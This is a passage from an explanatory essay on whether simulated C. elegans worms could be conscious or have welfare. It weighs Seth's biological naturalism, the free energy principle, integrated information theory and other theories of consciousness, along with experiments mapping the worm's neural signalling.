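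Every living cell, including every neuron, works to keep itself in existence, and there is evidence that some spikes help neurons do this. Biologists call a system *autopoietic*, from the Greek for "self-producing", if it continually rebuilds its own components and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, as a cell does. A car factory doesn't make itself, and a computer running a worm simulation doesn't make computer parts. Seth argues that what an autopoietic system does can't be separated from what it is. If feeling arises from this kind of self-maintenance, copying the pattern of neural activity onto a computer would leave out the process that produces feeling.

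Seth's argument bears on welfare more directly than most arguments about consciousness because it offers an explanation of valence. A simulated worm's "energy" can fall to zero, and the program will keep running as long as the computer has power. Unlike a living worm, the simulation doesn't depend on its own efforts to continue existing.

The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. Perceptual illusions support the idea that the brain interprets its signals, but the claim about emotion is much harder to test. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Seth describes a 1970s study in which men crossed either a stable bridge or a frightening one, then met a woman who gave them her phone number. Those who had crossed the frightening bridge were more likely to call her, perhaps because they had mistaken fear for attraction. Seth himself says this is not evidence that the brain continually predicts the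 body's signals.

The hardest step in Seth's case is going from explaining consciousness to creating it. Seth distinguishes two claims. The first is that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living things, and the second is that consciousness depends on living material. He considers the first easier to defend, and said in the interview that nobody can yet demonstrate the second. The first doesn't imply the second. We can't fully understand the heart without knowing that it evolved to keep an animal alive, but an artificial heart pumps blood without being alive.

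### The free energy principle

Seth tries to strengthen the connection between prediction and life with the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The principle starts from the fact that an animal can survive only within a narrow range of conditions. Signals of conditions outside that range are improbable for that kind of animal. The *surprisal* of a signal *o*, defined as −ln p(*o*), measures how improbable the signal is, where p(*o*) is its probability according to the animal's model of the world.

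An animal can't calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the signal. In principle it can calculate something called *variational free energy*, written F, from the signal and its current guess about the cause. The two are related by an inequality:

F ≥ −ln p(*o*)

Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, so an animal that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low. The gap between them measures how far the animal's guess is from the best possible one.

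In this example, which uses invented numbers, an animal's model treats 90% of places as safe and 10% as dangerous, and gives heat a probability of 10% in safe places and 80% in dangerous ones. The model's overall probability of heat is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. The animal now feels heat.

| What the animal does | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Still guesses that it is 90% likely to be safe | 1.77 | 2.09 |
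| Revises its guess to 53%, the best one given the heat | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Moves somewhere without heat and makes the best guess there | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Revising the guess closes the gap between free energy and surprisal, and moving away lowers surprisal, so both perception and action can reduce free energy. An animal that keeps its average surprisal low over time tends to stay in the conditions that keep it alive.

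The disputed step is the link to metabolism. Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, while the free energy that metabolism uses is physical energy available to do work. Seth suggests that reducing one may in some physical sense be the same as reducing the other. He appeals partly to Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. He also cites work suggesting that accurate predictions save energy by making energy-intensive changes of state unnecessary. But he acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the equivalence means and about how the free energy principle relates to autopoiesis.

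There are good reasons to doubt Seth's case. The animal's free energy fell from 2.09 to 1.77 in a pencil-and-paper calculation, and nothing in the calculation has a metabolism. Landauer's principle applies to laptops as well as to cells, so it can't be what makes cells special. One argument in the LessWrong thread is that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think language models more likely to be conscious. Kleiner likewise objects, in the published commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

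Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees with Seth about biology but raises a different objection. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* argues that animals act to get things done, whether or not this makes their sensations more predictable. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in his den ambushing prey. Staying there is the least surprising thing he can do, but he has to leave to mate. Seth has answered similar objections by saying that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction doesn't keep anything the same for the spider, whose body regulates itself well in the den.

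His other example is corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea. Good timing makes fertilisation more likely, but the coral never finds out whether it succeeded, so acting well can't make its future sensations smoother. Godfrey-Smith thinks that saying the population "registers" the outcome, because genes for good timing spread, turns prediction into a metaphor and places no constraint on what any individual does.

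These examples count against the ambitious version of predictive processing, which holds that everything an organism does serves to reduce surprise. Godfrey-Smith allows that a modest version may be true of perception in complex animals. Seth could adopt that version, but he would then need another way to connect feeling with what goes on inside every cell. None of this makes a digital worm more likely to feel. Godfrey-Smith still thinks biology matters, but he thinks Seth's theory of why it matters is wrong.

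### Five scenarios for a simulated worm

Seth sets out five scenarios for whether and how artificial consciousness might be possible. He wrote them about AI, so the table's entries for worms are inferences from them. In every row except the top one, the living worm is assumed to be conscious.

| Scenario | What consciousness requires | The three worm copies on a laptop | Digital minds generally |
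|---|---|---|---|
| Along for the ride | Enough intelligence | None is conscious, and neither is the living worm | Conscious once they are intelligent enough |
| Theory-based computation | The computations that a correct theory specifies | Any copy that performs them is conscious | Conscious if someone builds in the right computations |
| Substrate-dependent computation | Computations that only some materials can perform | Doubtful for all three | Doubtful on ordinary computers, possible on special hardware |
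| Substrate-dependent, weak | Physical properties such as electromagnetic fields or precise timing | Probably none | Possible only in hardware with those properties |
| Substrate-dependent, strong | Living material | None | Possible only if the machine is alive |

In the *along for the ride* scenario, consciousness emerges by itself as AI gets smarter, perhaps when it reaches human level. Seth thinks this is implausible and appeals to people because they tend to associate consciousness with intelligence. A threshold of human-level intelligence would also exclude worms and flies, so someone who thinks a worm can suffer already has a reason to reject it.

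*Theory-based computation* is the most favourable scenario for a simulated worm, and the one where the differences between the copies matter most. Seth mentions, for example, global workspace theory, on which consciousness depends on making information widely available to different processes. A behavioural copy would have a workspace only if training happened to produce one. A connectome copy could inherit the worm's workspace, if the worm has one and its wiring is enough to reproduce it. If the workspace depended on chemistry within or between neurons, only the molecular copy would have it.

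What Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation is an example of *substrate-dependent computation*, because it can't be separated from the hardware that performs it. Ordinary computing is "immortal" because a program can outlive any particular machine, but the machine uses energy to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that any computing they do is mortal. If so, a laptop could at best approximate the worm's computations by performing different ones. Seth leaves open whether that would be enough, so even the molecular copy might not be.

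In the *weak* substrate-dependent scenario, consciousness depends on things a nervous system does that aren't computations. Suppose it depends on a continuous electromagnetic field. The molecular copy would accurately list the field's strength at thousands of points, but the laptop's field would be nothing like the worm's. An electronic device that produced the right field might be conscious even if it contained far less information about the worm's molecules.

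Seth is drawn to the *strong* scenario, in which consciousness depends on living material itself and no program on an ordinary computer could have it. On this view, a simulated worm, a simulated fly and an uploaded human would all lack consciousness. Putting the worm program in a robot that had to find its own charger would bring it somewhat closer to being alive. Seth says a robot could have real needs for energy and repair, and so a real though non-biological form of self-regulation. But it still wouldn't produce its own parts, so it would not be autopoietic.

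Whether a simulation copies the connectome or the molecules therefore matters a great deal if computation is sufficient for consciousness, but hardly at all if living material is necessary. In the strong scenario, a few hundred living neurons in a dish could be a better candidate for feeling than a perfect digital copy of an entire fly. Seth says in the 2026 essay that he worries more about cerebral organoids, small brain-like structures grown from human stem cells, than about new language models.

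### Critics, and what Seth does not claim

Seth is more cautious than some of the replies suggest. He says his arguments don't disprove computational functionalism, and that his own case "may well be wrong". In the 2026 essay he says he has no knock-down argument and that biological naturalism remains a minority view. *Steam-engine naturalism*, a preprint responding to him, nevertheless describes him as trying to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness. *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, David Reichert's response, treats Seth's article as a prominent example of the view that AI can't be conscious on hardware like today's.

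Seth thinks living systems that aren't based on carbon might be conscious, so a worm built from unfamiliar materials could be conscious if it really maintained and rebuilt itself. But he doesn't think everything alive is conscious, and compares life without consciousness to wind without a storm. Being alive therefore doesn't settle whether *C. elegans* is conscious. Seth says it is almost impossible to tell whether a bumblebee or a bacterium is conscious, and that flexible, goal-directed behaviour that draws on many kinds of information is a better sign of consciousness than reflexes.

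Some of the disagreement is about words. *AI intelligence, consciousness, and sentience* (2024), a blog post on an earlier version of Seth's article, suggests replacing "computation" with "logical processing", and argues that brains and computers both do it despite their very different designs. Whether brains compute then depends on how narrowly we define computing. Seth knows that a broader definition would make his computational and non-computational scenarios harder to distinguish. He replies that this makes little difference, because the broader kinds of computation are also more closely tied to particular materials, so calling the worm's chemistry "computation" doesn't give a laptop that chemistry.

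Schwitzgebel asks what exactly living things have that computers lack, and why it matters. He divides biological naturalism into two "flavours". On the first, computers can't achieve some broad kind of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism or don't organise themselves in the right way. On the second, a computer could match an animal in all such respects and still lack consciousness because of what it is made of. He finds neither entirely compelling.

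It is unclear whether Seth thinks autopoiesis matters because of what it enables an animal to do. If he does, he needs to identify something psychological that a worm can do and a simulation can't. If he thinks it matters regardless, he faces Schwitzgebel's argument about the frog and the computer that matches it. Seth says his strong scenario is neutral on the related question of whether living material matters for its intrinsic properties or for what its parts do at a very fine grain. This neutrality is reasonable given how little anyone knows, but it leaves Schwitzgebel's question about why life matters unanswered.

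Seth doesn't accept that the burden of proof is all on his side. He points out that every system we know to be conscious is also alive, and argues that biological naturalism is therefore no more speculative than computational functionalism. This is weak evidence that consciousness requires life. Until people built calculating machines, everything that could do arithmetic was alive too, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that arithmetic requires life.

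Researchers also draw opposite conclusions from the same unusual organisms. Michael Levin's group has made "xenobots", clusters of frog cells that organise themselves and behave in ways nobody would expect from the cells' evolutionary history. Seth takes them to illustrate the potential of living material, which he thinks computational functionalism ignores. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to his article, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could be conscious. Xenobots don't settle this disagreement, because nobody has shown that they are conscious, and even if they are, they consist of living cells.

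In *The Stuff Matters: Consciousness, computation, and biology*, his response to the commentaries, Seth still claims that an organism's material is important. Every living cell is autopoietic, so to make that claim convincing, a biological naturalist has to explain why only some living things feel. Seth's best suggestion is that consciousness also requires an organism to combine many signals from its body and surroundings to survive. That condition is plausible, but combining signals is also the requirement that a computer is best able to meet.

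## What mathematical theories of consciousness say about a simulated network

Combining signals is also central to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. In this theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, whatever program it is running, and computers score poorly. The mathematics is precise enough to calculate one score for a small network and a different one for a computer that simulates it.

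### Integrated information

Tononi starts from experience. An experience is informative because having it rules out many others. It is also unified, since someone who sees a winking face sees the eye and the mouth in a single experience. He infers that the physical basis of experience must have matching properties.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains the mathematics informally. A network's current state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. The *cause-effect structure* is the full pattern of these limits, for groups of units as well as for the whole network. *Integrated information*, or Φ (phi), measures how much of this structure disappears when you divide the network in the way that removes the least. If that division removes nothing, the network is only a collection of separate parts and has no experience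 as a whole.

Two networks of two units each illustrate the idea. In the first, each unit copies the other's last state, and in the second, each unit copies its own. Both networks start with one unit on and the other off, so the next state of each is certain. If the links between the units are cut and a coin toss replaces any missing signal, the first network has only a one in four chance of reaching that state, a loss of log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.25) = 2 bits. The second network loses nothing because its units don't depend on each other.

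The full calculation also works backwards to possible causes, and it adds up contributions from groups of units and from the overlaps between them, so even a small network can have a large score. Chandaria and colleagues show a six-unit network whose signals run mostly one way, with a Φ of 0.48, and a six-unit lattice with many feedback loops, with a Φ of 11,452. Φ is measured in "ibits", or intrinsic bits, which depend on the system's own causes and effects and not on what an observer knows.

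### Four units and the computer that simulates them

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to a network of four units and a simple computer that simulates it. The units, P, Q, R and S, are each on or off. Fixed rules determine what each unit does next, so a table with 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 rows can list every state of the network and the state that follows it.

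The computer has 117 on-off units and is a stored-program computer, meaning that it keeps its instructions in memory. It stores the network's current state, works out the next state from the instructions, and writes the result back. To make it simulate a different network, a programmer changes the contents of its memory, not its wiring.

The computer has 29 times as many units as the network, and the two produce the same outputs from the same starting state. But Chandaria and colleagues report that the network has 391.25 ibits of integrated information (Φ), while the computer has less than 6.

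The difference comes from how the parts interact. P, Q, R and S act on one another directly, so any cut destroys a lot of structure. In the computer, the units that store P's value affect the units that store Q's only through shared machinery, and mostly in one direction, so dividing the computer destroys little structure. Findlay and colleagues also show that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated network does.

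A computational functionalist need not accept this as a counterexample. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the two systems have the same inputs and outputs but follow different algorithms, and computational functionalists care about the algorithm.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* contains an example with a closer match. Three circuits could each control a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. Each circuit has three on-off units, which gives it eight possible states, and it cycles through all eight, one step per coin. The circuits therefore match in the order of their overall states as well as in their inputs and outputs. They differ in which on-off pattern stands for which number of coins, and so in which units affect which. One circuit has no integrated information as a whole and, as Campero and colleagues describe, splits into two smaller systems.

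Even the tollbooth doesn't contradict the principle that Chalmers defends with his replacement argument. His notion of functional organisation includes how each component's state depends on the others, and the three circuits differ in those dependencies. His disagreement with IIT is about programs. A simulation of the worm stores a number for each neuron, and the processor updates the numbers according to the worm's wiring. Chalmers thinks this can give the computer the worm's causal organisation, but Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch think it can't. In *Consciousness*, they compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. Like Seth's rainstorm, the star illustrates their view but doesn't show that experience is more like mass than like addition.

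### The worm on a laptop and on a circuit board

According to IIT, none of the three simulated worms would have the worm's experience if it ran on a laptop, and adding nitric oxide to the program would not change that. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer would probably break down into many parts with little meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Some of these parts might have a trace of integrated information, since a score below 6 ibits need not be zero. But that trace would belong to the hardware and would not depend on whether the simulated worm was feeding or recoiling from heat.

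The conclusion could be the opposite for a circuit board with a separate physical circuit for each of the 302 neurons. According to *The Problem with Phi*, Tononi and Koch have claimed that a neuromorphic device with connectivity and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, while an emulation of the brain on a conventional computer would not. But some digital neuromorphic chips use one circuit for many model neurons in turn, which makes them more like the laptop. The board would also have to match whatever causal structure inside the neurons contributes to the worm's experience.

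Under IIT, a worm with feedback among its neurons very probably has some integrated information, since even four units can have hundreds of ibits. Nobody can calculate how much the worm has, because the number of possible groups rises from 15 for four units to about 10<sup>91</sup> for 302 neurons. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) says that the full mathematics is feasible only for very small networks. The claim that the worm has integrated information is therefore an extrapolation from toy examples.

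IIT's verdict is also about consciousness, which need not involve welfare. Albantakis describes detailed IIT accounts of why space feels extended and why time seems to flow, but neither explains why an experience would feel bad. If IIT is true, a board with the worm's cause-effect structure would have the same discomfort as the worm, but someone examining that structure would still need to know which part of it was the discomfort.

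IIT also implies that idle machinery can affect experience, which Maudlin found incredible. A silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, because its silence, like its firing, limits what can happen next. Destroying one of the worm's silent neurons could therefore change what the worm feels, even if every other neuron kept firing as before. Albantakis says researchers are now evaluating the prediction that silent neurons can contribute to experience.

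### Objections to integrated information theory

The best evidence for IIT comes from human brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem to contribute to experience, which IIT explains by its separate modules and largely one-way wiring. The theory also explains why people lose consciousness in deep sleep, when interactions among cortical neurons break down. But these facts mainly support what some writers call "weak" IIT, the claim that integration accompanies consciousness in brains. The theory's conclusion about laptops depends on "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with cause-effect structure in any system. Someone could accept the evidence about sleep and still think simulated integration is enough for consciousness.

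The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that strong IIT implies that the wrong things are conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he returns to his example of a circuit that decodes Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors in stored or transmitted data. According to the theory, a large enough decoder would have such a high Φ that it would be vastly more conscious than we are. Tononi replied by defending the idea that a large grid of simple units could be conscious. His reply is consistent, but it removes an obvious way of showing that the theory is wrong, because it is hard to think of an artefact that would count against the theory if a huge decoder doesn't.

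Another objection, the *unfolding argument*, is that no experiment that relies on reports could show that feedback is necessary for experience. If a network with feedback runs for a thousand steps, an engineer could build a second network with a separate copy of every unit for each step, so that signals only move forwards. For the worm, this would take 302 × 1,000 = 302,000 units. The unfolded network would respond just as the original did over those steps, but its Φ would be zero because it has no feedback. A person whose brain was unfolded in this way would give the same reports as before.

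Albantakis replies that the argument leaves out people's own experience. Healthy adults know that they are conscious when they say so, so their reports are good evidence in a way that the unfolded network's would not be. She thinks we should trust a theory if it explains human experience well, and that we can then apply it elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that no experiment on worms could directly support IIT's conclusions about them.

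Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that theories based on function, not only IIT, have trouble being both falsifiable and non-trivial. He proposes that consciousness requires continual learning. If he is right, a copy of a connectome could be conscious only if its connection strengths changed with experience.

### Computing in the right way

The philosopher Wanja Wiese is also doubtful about laptops, but he doesn't rely on Φ. In *Artificial consciousness* (2024), he assumes that certain computations are sufficient for consciousness in living organisms. He then uses the free energy principle to look for what else a machine performing the same computations might need to be conscious.

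On this principle, an organism has two descriptions. Its *physical dynamics* are the changes in its internal states. Its *computational dynamics* are the changes in the probabilities that those states encode, such as how likely it is that there is heat nearby. The physical dynamics fix the computational dynamics, but very different physical systems could have the same computational dynamics. Wiese derives four conditions that conscious organisms meet and ordinary computers do not:

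- **Implementation:** the system's hardware strongly constrains its computations.
- **Energy:** the computations use relatively little energy.
- **Causal flow:** causes and effects in the computation match causes and effects among the physical parts.
- **Existence:** the system continues to exist partly because of its computations.

Wiese doesn't think an artificial system must meet the implementation or energy condition. Consciousness may have evolved several times in quite different animals, so the details of one kind of hardware are unlikely to be essential. He thinks the existence condition may be too strong, because justifying it requires strong assumptions about consciousness. He favors the causal-flow condition.

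In a living worm, heat acts on sensory neurons, which act on other neurons, which drive the muscles that move the worm somewhere hotter or cooler. In a laptop, the number for heat never acts directly on the number for a sensory neuron, because the processor makes every change. The laptop therefore performs the worm's computation with a different causal flow. Wiese says that requiring the same causal flow is more demanding than Shiller's requirement of a straightforward correspondence between roles and material parts. Hardware that computes within its memory could come closer to meeting Wiese's condition, and so could the board with 302 circuits.

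A reasonable objection to Wiese's condition is that neurons use intermediaries too. At many synapses, one cell releases molecules that drift across a gap to the next. Wiese can reply that each synapse belongs to a particular connection, whereas the processor handles every connection in the simulation. That physical difference is real, but he needs a further assumption to conclude that it determines whether anyone feels discomfort. He presents the condition as a serious candidate and doesn't claim to have proved it.

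### Computations that die with their hardware

Wiese explains the implementation condition using Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between mortal and immortal computation. Copying the connection strengths of one person's brain into another's would be useless because the brains are wired differently, so what the first brain had learned would be lost when it died.

The distinction between mortal and immortal computation is hard to apply to the worm. Its neurons and connections vary so little from one animal to the next that connection strengths copied from one worm might work tolerably well in another. If so, the worm's computations are less mortal than ours, meaning they depend less on the particular nervous system that runs them.

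In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) argues that computational functionalism itself implies that consciousness is a mortal computation. If so, consciousness is neither a program nor a computation in Turing's sense. He takes this as an initial reason to doubt that any current or near-future AI is conscious, because all of it uses immortal computation. The same doubt would apply to a worm simulated on a laptop, which also uses immortal computation.

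Seth objects that this argument seems to lead to a contradiction, presumably because computational functionalists usually hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness on any hardware that can perform it. If they also have to say that the computation can't be separated from its hardware, their view seems to undermine itself. Kleiner could avoid this by using "computation" in a broader sense that includes some facts about the hardware. His position would then be consistent, but it would offer little support for the idea that a worm's mind could be moved to a laptop.

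Kleiner leaves open the possibility that consciousness is a mortal computation that immortal computations can nevertheless realise. Whether this makes sense depends on how researchers define mortal computation more precisely, so his argument doesn't strictly rule out consciousness in a worm simulated on a laptop.

### Whether neurons can be separated from their chemistry

Researchers could measure whether knowing a worm's chemistry improves predictions of its neural activity, as Seth expects it would. Barnett and Seth (2023) use the term *dynamical independence* for the case where such knowledge brings no improvement, and they measure how far a system falls short of it. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) describes an earlier measure of the same kind.

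For example, suppose that a motor neuron has a 50% chance of firing next, judging by neural activity alone. But the chance is 90% when a certain chemical is abundant and 10% when it is scarce, and the worm spends half its time in each condition. Without the chemistry, the uncertainty about whether the neuron will fire is 1 bit. With it, the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. The chemistry therefore provides about 0.53 bits that the neural activity doesn't. A score of zero would mean that, given the neural activity, the neuron's firing is independent of the chemistry.

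The score depends on how much of the past the prediction uses. If the neurons release the chemical themselves, a modeller might be able to infer how much is present from a record of their recent firing, and could then keep that record and leave the chemical out. The score also depends on which neurons the researchers study together, because a whole group may be nearly independent of finer details even when its individual members are not.

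Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when a natural system has something like software. They use *causal closure*, which concerns interventions as well as predictions. If an experimenter sets the worm's neurons to a certain state, causal closure requires the same result however the underlying molecules are arranged. *Emergence* (2025) compares this to changing a computer's code, which reliably controls the hardware whatever the individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues show that causal closure is equivalent to *informational closure*, in which finer details don't improve predictions at the higher level.

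If the worm's neurons were causally closed, a connectome copy with the right connection strengths could capture their dynamics. Otherwise, the copy would perform the wrong computation, and even a computational functionalist would have a reason to ask for a more detailed copy.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru expect brains to fail such tests. *Biological computation* (Research in Estonia, 2026) presents their "biological computationalism" as a third path between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. They argue that processes in the brain are so closely connected across scales, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, that a change at one scale alters the whole computation. Brains also compute with continuous quantities, such as ion flows and electric fields, and not only with separate spikes. Milinkovic and Aru think consciousness may need hardware that computes in this way,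 but they don't restrict it to carbon-based life.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) asks why consciousness should require biological computation when other things the body does, such as motor control, don't. The neurons that make a worm crawl use ions and electric fields, yet a robot can crawl without either. The circuits in our spinal cord also compute in this biological way without making us aware of what they do, so biological computation can't be sufficient for consciousness, though it might still be necessary.

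Alexander Lerchner argues against digital consciousness even when a simulation performs the right computation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends his "abstraction fallacy" argument against the idea that computational structures in artificial systems can themselves be conscious. He argues that a computation is an abstraction, and that a "mapmaker" must decide which physical systems count as performing it. For example, a voltage in a laptop represents a worm's neuron firing only because someone has decided what the voltage stands for.

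Lerchner is right that people choose what the voltages represent, but the voltages affect one another whether or not anyone interprets them. Causal closure provides a way to find groupings of physical states that follow their own laws. A mapmaker who used it would discover at least part of the structure rather than impose all of it. This leaves open whether the structure feels anything.

### When the right computation is enough

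On other theories, running on a laptop does not rule out consciousness. According to *global workspace theory*, many specialised processes work separately and compete for access to a shared workspace. Information becomes conscious when it wins this competition and the workspace broadcasts it to all the other processes. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says it appears possible to build such features into conventional systems. If this architecture is sufficient for consciousness, a connectome copy that preserved the worm's workspace would be conscious too.

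But the worm may not have a workspace to preserve. The weighted sum that helps determine whether the worm crosses a barrier towards food involves a kind of competition, but that doesn't show that the winning signal becomes available to many different processes. A workspace should also be able to keep information active after a stimulus has gone. Worms have failed trace conditioning, which depends on a similar ability, and Becerra and colleagues list selective attention in worms as unknown. On a demanding version of the theory, the worm probably has no workspace, so even a perfect copy would lack one.

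A less demanding version has the opposite problem, because very simple systems can satisfy it. Albantakis discusses a network of two outer neurons connected to a small workspace with feedback, which meets the theory's functional criteria. The worm might easily meet them too, but so might a program a few lines long. Supporters of the theory usually resist calling such small networks conscious. Albantakis argues that adding a minimum size just to exclude them would be unscientific, and that nobody has defined a workspace precisely enough to identify one in an arbitrary system. Until someone does, we can't use the theory to say with confidence whether the worm or its copy is conscious.

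A simulated fly is more likely than a simulated worm to have a workspace copied from the original animal. A fly can attend to one of two flickering objects, and training can change which one it attends to, so information seems to compete in its brain. This doesn't establish whether the winning information is broadcast widely, which a workspace also requires.

*Recurrent processing theory* is more favourable to a simulated worm. On this theory, experience arises when later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones. The worm has such feedback, including the loop that boosts the signal from ASH. If feedback in an algorithm is enough, a connectome copy that reproduced the right loops would be conscious, even on a laptop. If the feedback must be physical, a copy on a laptop may not be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues note that feedback also occurs in human brain circuits that have no link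 with consciousness. Supporters of the theory still have to specify which kind of feedback matters, and the worm might not have that kind.

IIT and global workspace theory can both give a worm simulated on a laptop a low chance of feeling anything, for opposite reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that IIT is true and the worm has a 95% chance of being conscious, but the laptop copy has only a 2% chance of preserving that consciousness. The copy then has about a 2% chance of being conscious. If the demanding version of workspace theory is true, the worm might have a 5% chance of being conscious and the copy a 90% chance of preserving that consciousness, which gives the copy a 4.5% chance. Running the simulation on a suitable circuit board could greatly raise the copy's chance under IIT, while simulating a fly instead of a worm would raise it under workspace theory.

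In the table, the living worm is assumed to be conscious and to have what each theory requires. The board has a separate physical circuit for each neuron.

| Theory | What a copy must reproduce | Behavioural copy on a laptop | Connectome copy on a laptop | Molecular copy on a laptop | Connectome copy on a board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | The physical cause-effect structure | Not conscious as the worm is | Not conscious as the worm is | Not conscious as the worm is | Conscious if the physical structure matches |
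| Wiese's causal-flow condition | The right computations, with matching physical causes and effects | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | Possibly conscious |
| Kleiner's mortal computation | A computation tied to its hardware | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible if the computation depends on that particular board |
| Biological computationalism | Continuous computation that connects many scales | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible only if the board computes in this way |
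| Global workspace theory, if the architecture is sufficient | Competition for a workspace that broadcasts information | Conscious only if training produced a workspace | Conscious if the wiring preserves the workspace | Conscious if the model preserves the workspace | Conscious if the wiring preserves the workspace |
| Recurrent processing theory, if feedback in an algorithm is enough | The right kind of feedback | Conscious only if training produced it | Conscious if the wiring preserves it | Conscious if the model preserves it | Conscious if the wiring preserves it |

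## Which mechanisms living neurons depend on

Under both global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory, a copy of a connectome running on a laptop could be conscious if the copied wiring produces the right activity. Experimenters can test whether wiring predicts a worm's activity by activating one neuron and watching the others.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons contained one protein that activates the cell when light strikes it and another that glows more brightly as calcium rises, which is a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they shone a laser on a spot the size of one neuron for up to half a second and recorded how the other neurons responded. With 113 worms they covered 186 of the 188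 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, counting each direction separately, which is about two thirds of the possible pairs.

Only 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, responded reliably enough to count as connected. A separate test identified pairs that reliably did not respond, and many pairs met neither standard. Responses varied a good deal from one stimulation to the next, sometimes disappearing or changing sign.

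A wiring diagram lists direct connections, but a signal in a living worm can take any route through the network. To make a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the connectome. They set each connection's strength by its number of synapses, estimated from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then activated each simulated neuron in turn, in effect testing a copy of the connectome against the living animal.

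The wiring did carry information. Directly wired pairs were more likely to respond than distant ones, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the predictions for individual pairs were poor. The researchers scored them with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average response every time scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

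One possible explanation is that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths or signs. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY because it also releases another. So Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

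### What the mutants add

Neurons can also communicate without synapses. They release some chemicals from packages called dense-core vesicles, and these chemicals drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Many are neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Others are monoamines, such as serotonin and dopamine.

Worms without a working *unc-31* gene lack a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents, but most signalling at their synapses continues. If signals outside synapses explain part of the mismatch between functional connections and the wiring, these mutants should have fewer functional connections than normal worms, and the remaining ones should match the wiring better. Randi and colleagues found both in 18 mutant worms. The match was still poor, so these signals explain only part of the mismatch.

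The neuron RID is a clear case. Its few outgoing synapses are weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take at least two steps and depend on single synapses found in only one of four mapped worms.

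The researchers also searched for pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in mutants, and found 53. They needed positive evidence of no response because they had far fewer mutants than normal worms, so they would have missed some real connections in the mutants for lack of data. In one of the 53 pairs, the AVD neuron on the right side of the body activates the one on the left. Three of the four wiring maps show no connection between these two neurons, and the fourth shows a very weak one.

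These experiments have limits. The mutants lacked the protein from the start of life, so their nervous systems may have developed differently. The mutation also blocks both monoamines and peptides, so we can't tell from a lost response which chemical was responsible. Even in the worms without the mutation, added genes cut their speed from about 0.15 millimetres a second to 0.02, and the experimenters held them still for the recordings. But the mutants carried the same added genes, so slowness can't easily explain why responses disappeared in them. The conclusion also doesn't depend wholly on the simulation's assumptions, since RID affects neurons to which it has almost no wiring.

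Some of these neuropeptide signals took less than a second. Researchers have usually thought that neuropeptides make neurons more or less excitable over minutes or hours. If they also act this quickly, a modeller who treats them as a fixed background can't expect to get the second-by-second activity right.

Randi and colleagues then used their measurements to predict which neurons' activity would rise and fall together in unstimulated worms. The measured responses predicted this better than either the number of synapses or the simulation built from the connectome. Each measured response describes how activity in one neuron changes activity in another, by whatever route, without representing any peptides. A model can therefore predict a worm's neural activity more accurately while representing less of its chemistry. Anyone who thinks the chemistry matters for feeling should not take this kind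 of accuracy as a sign that a copy has that chemistry.

### A map of signals that need no wires

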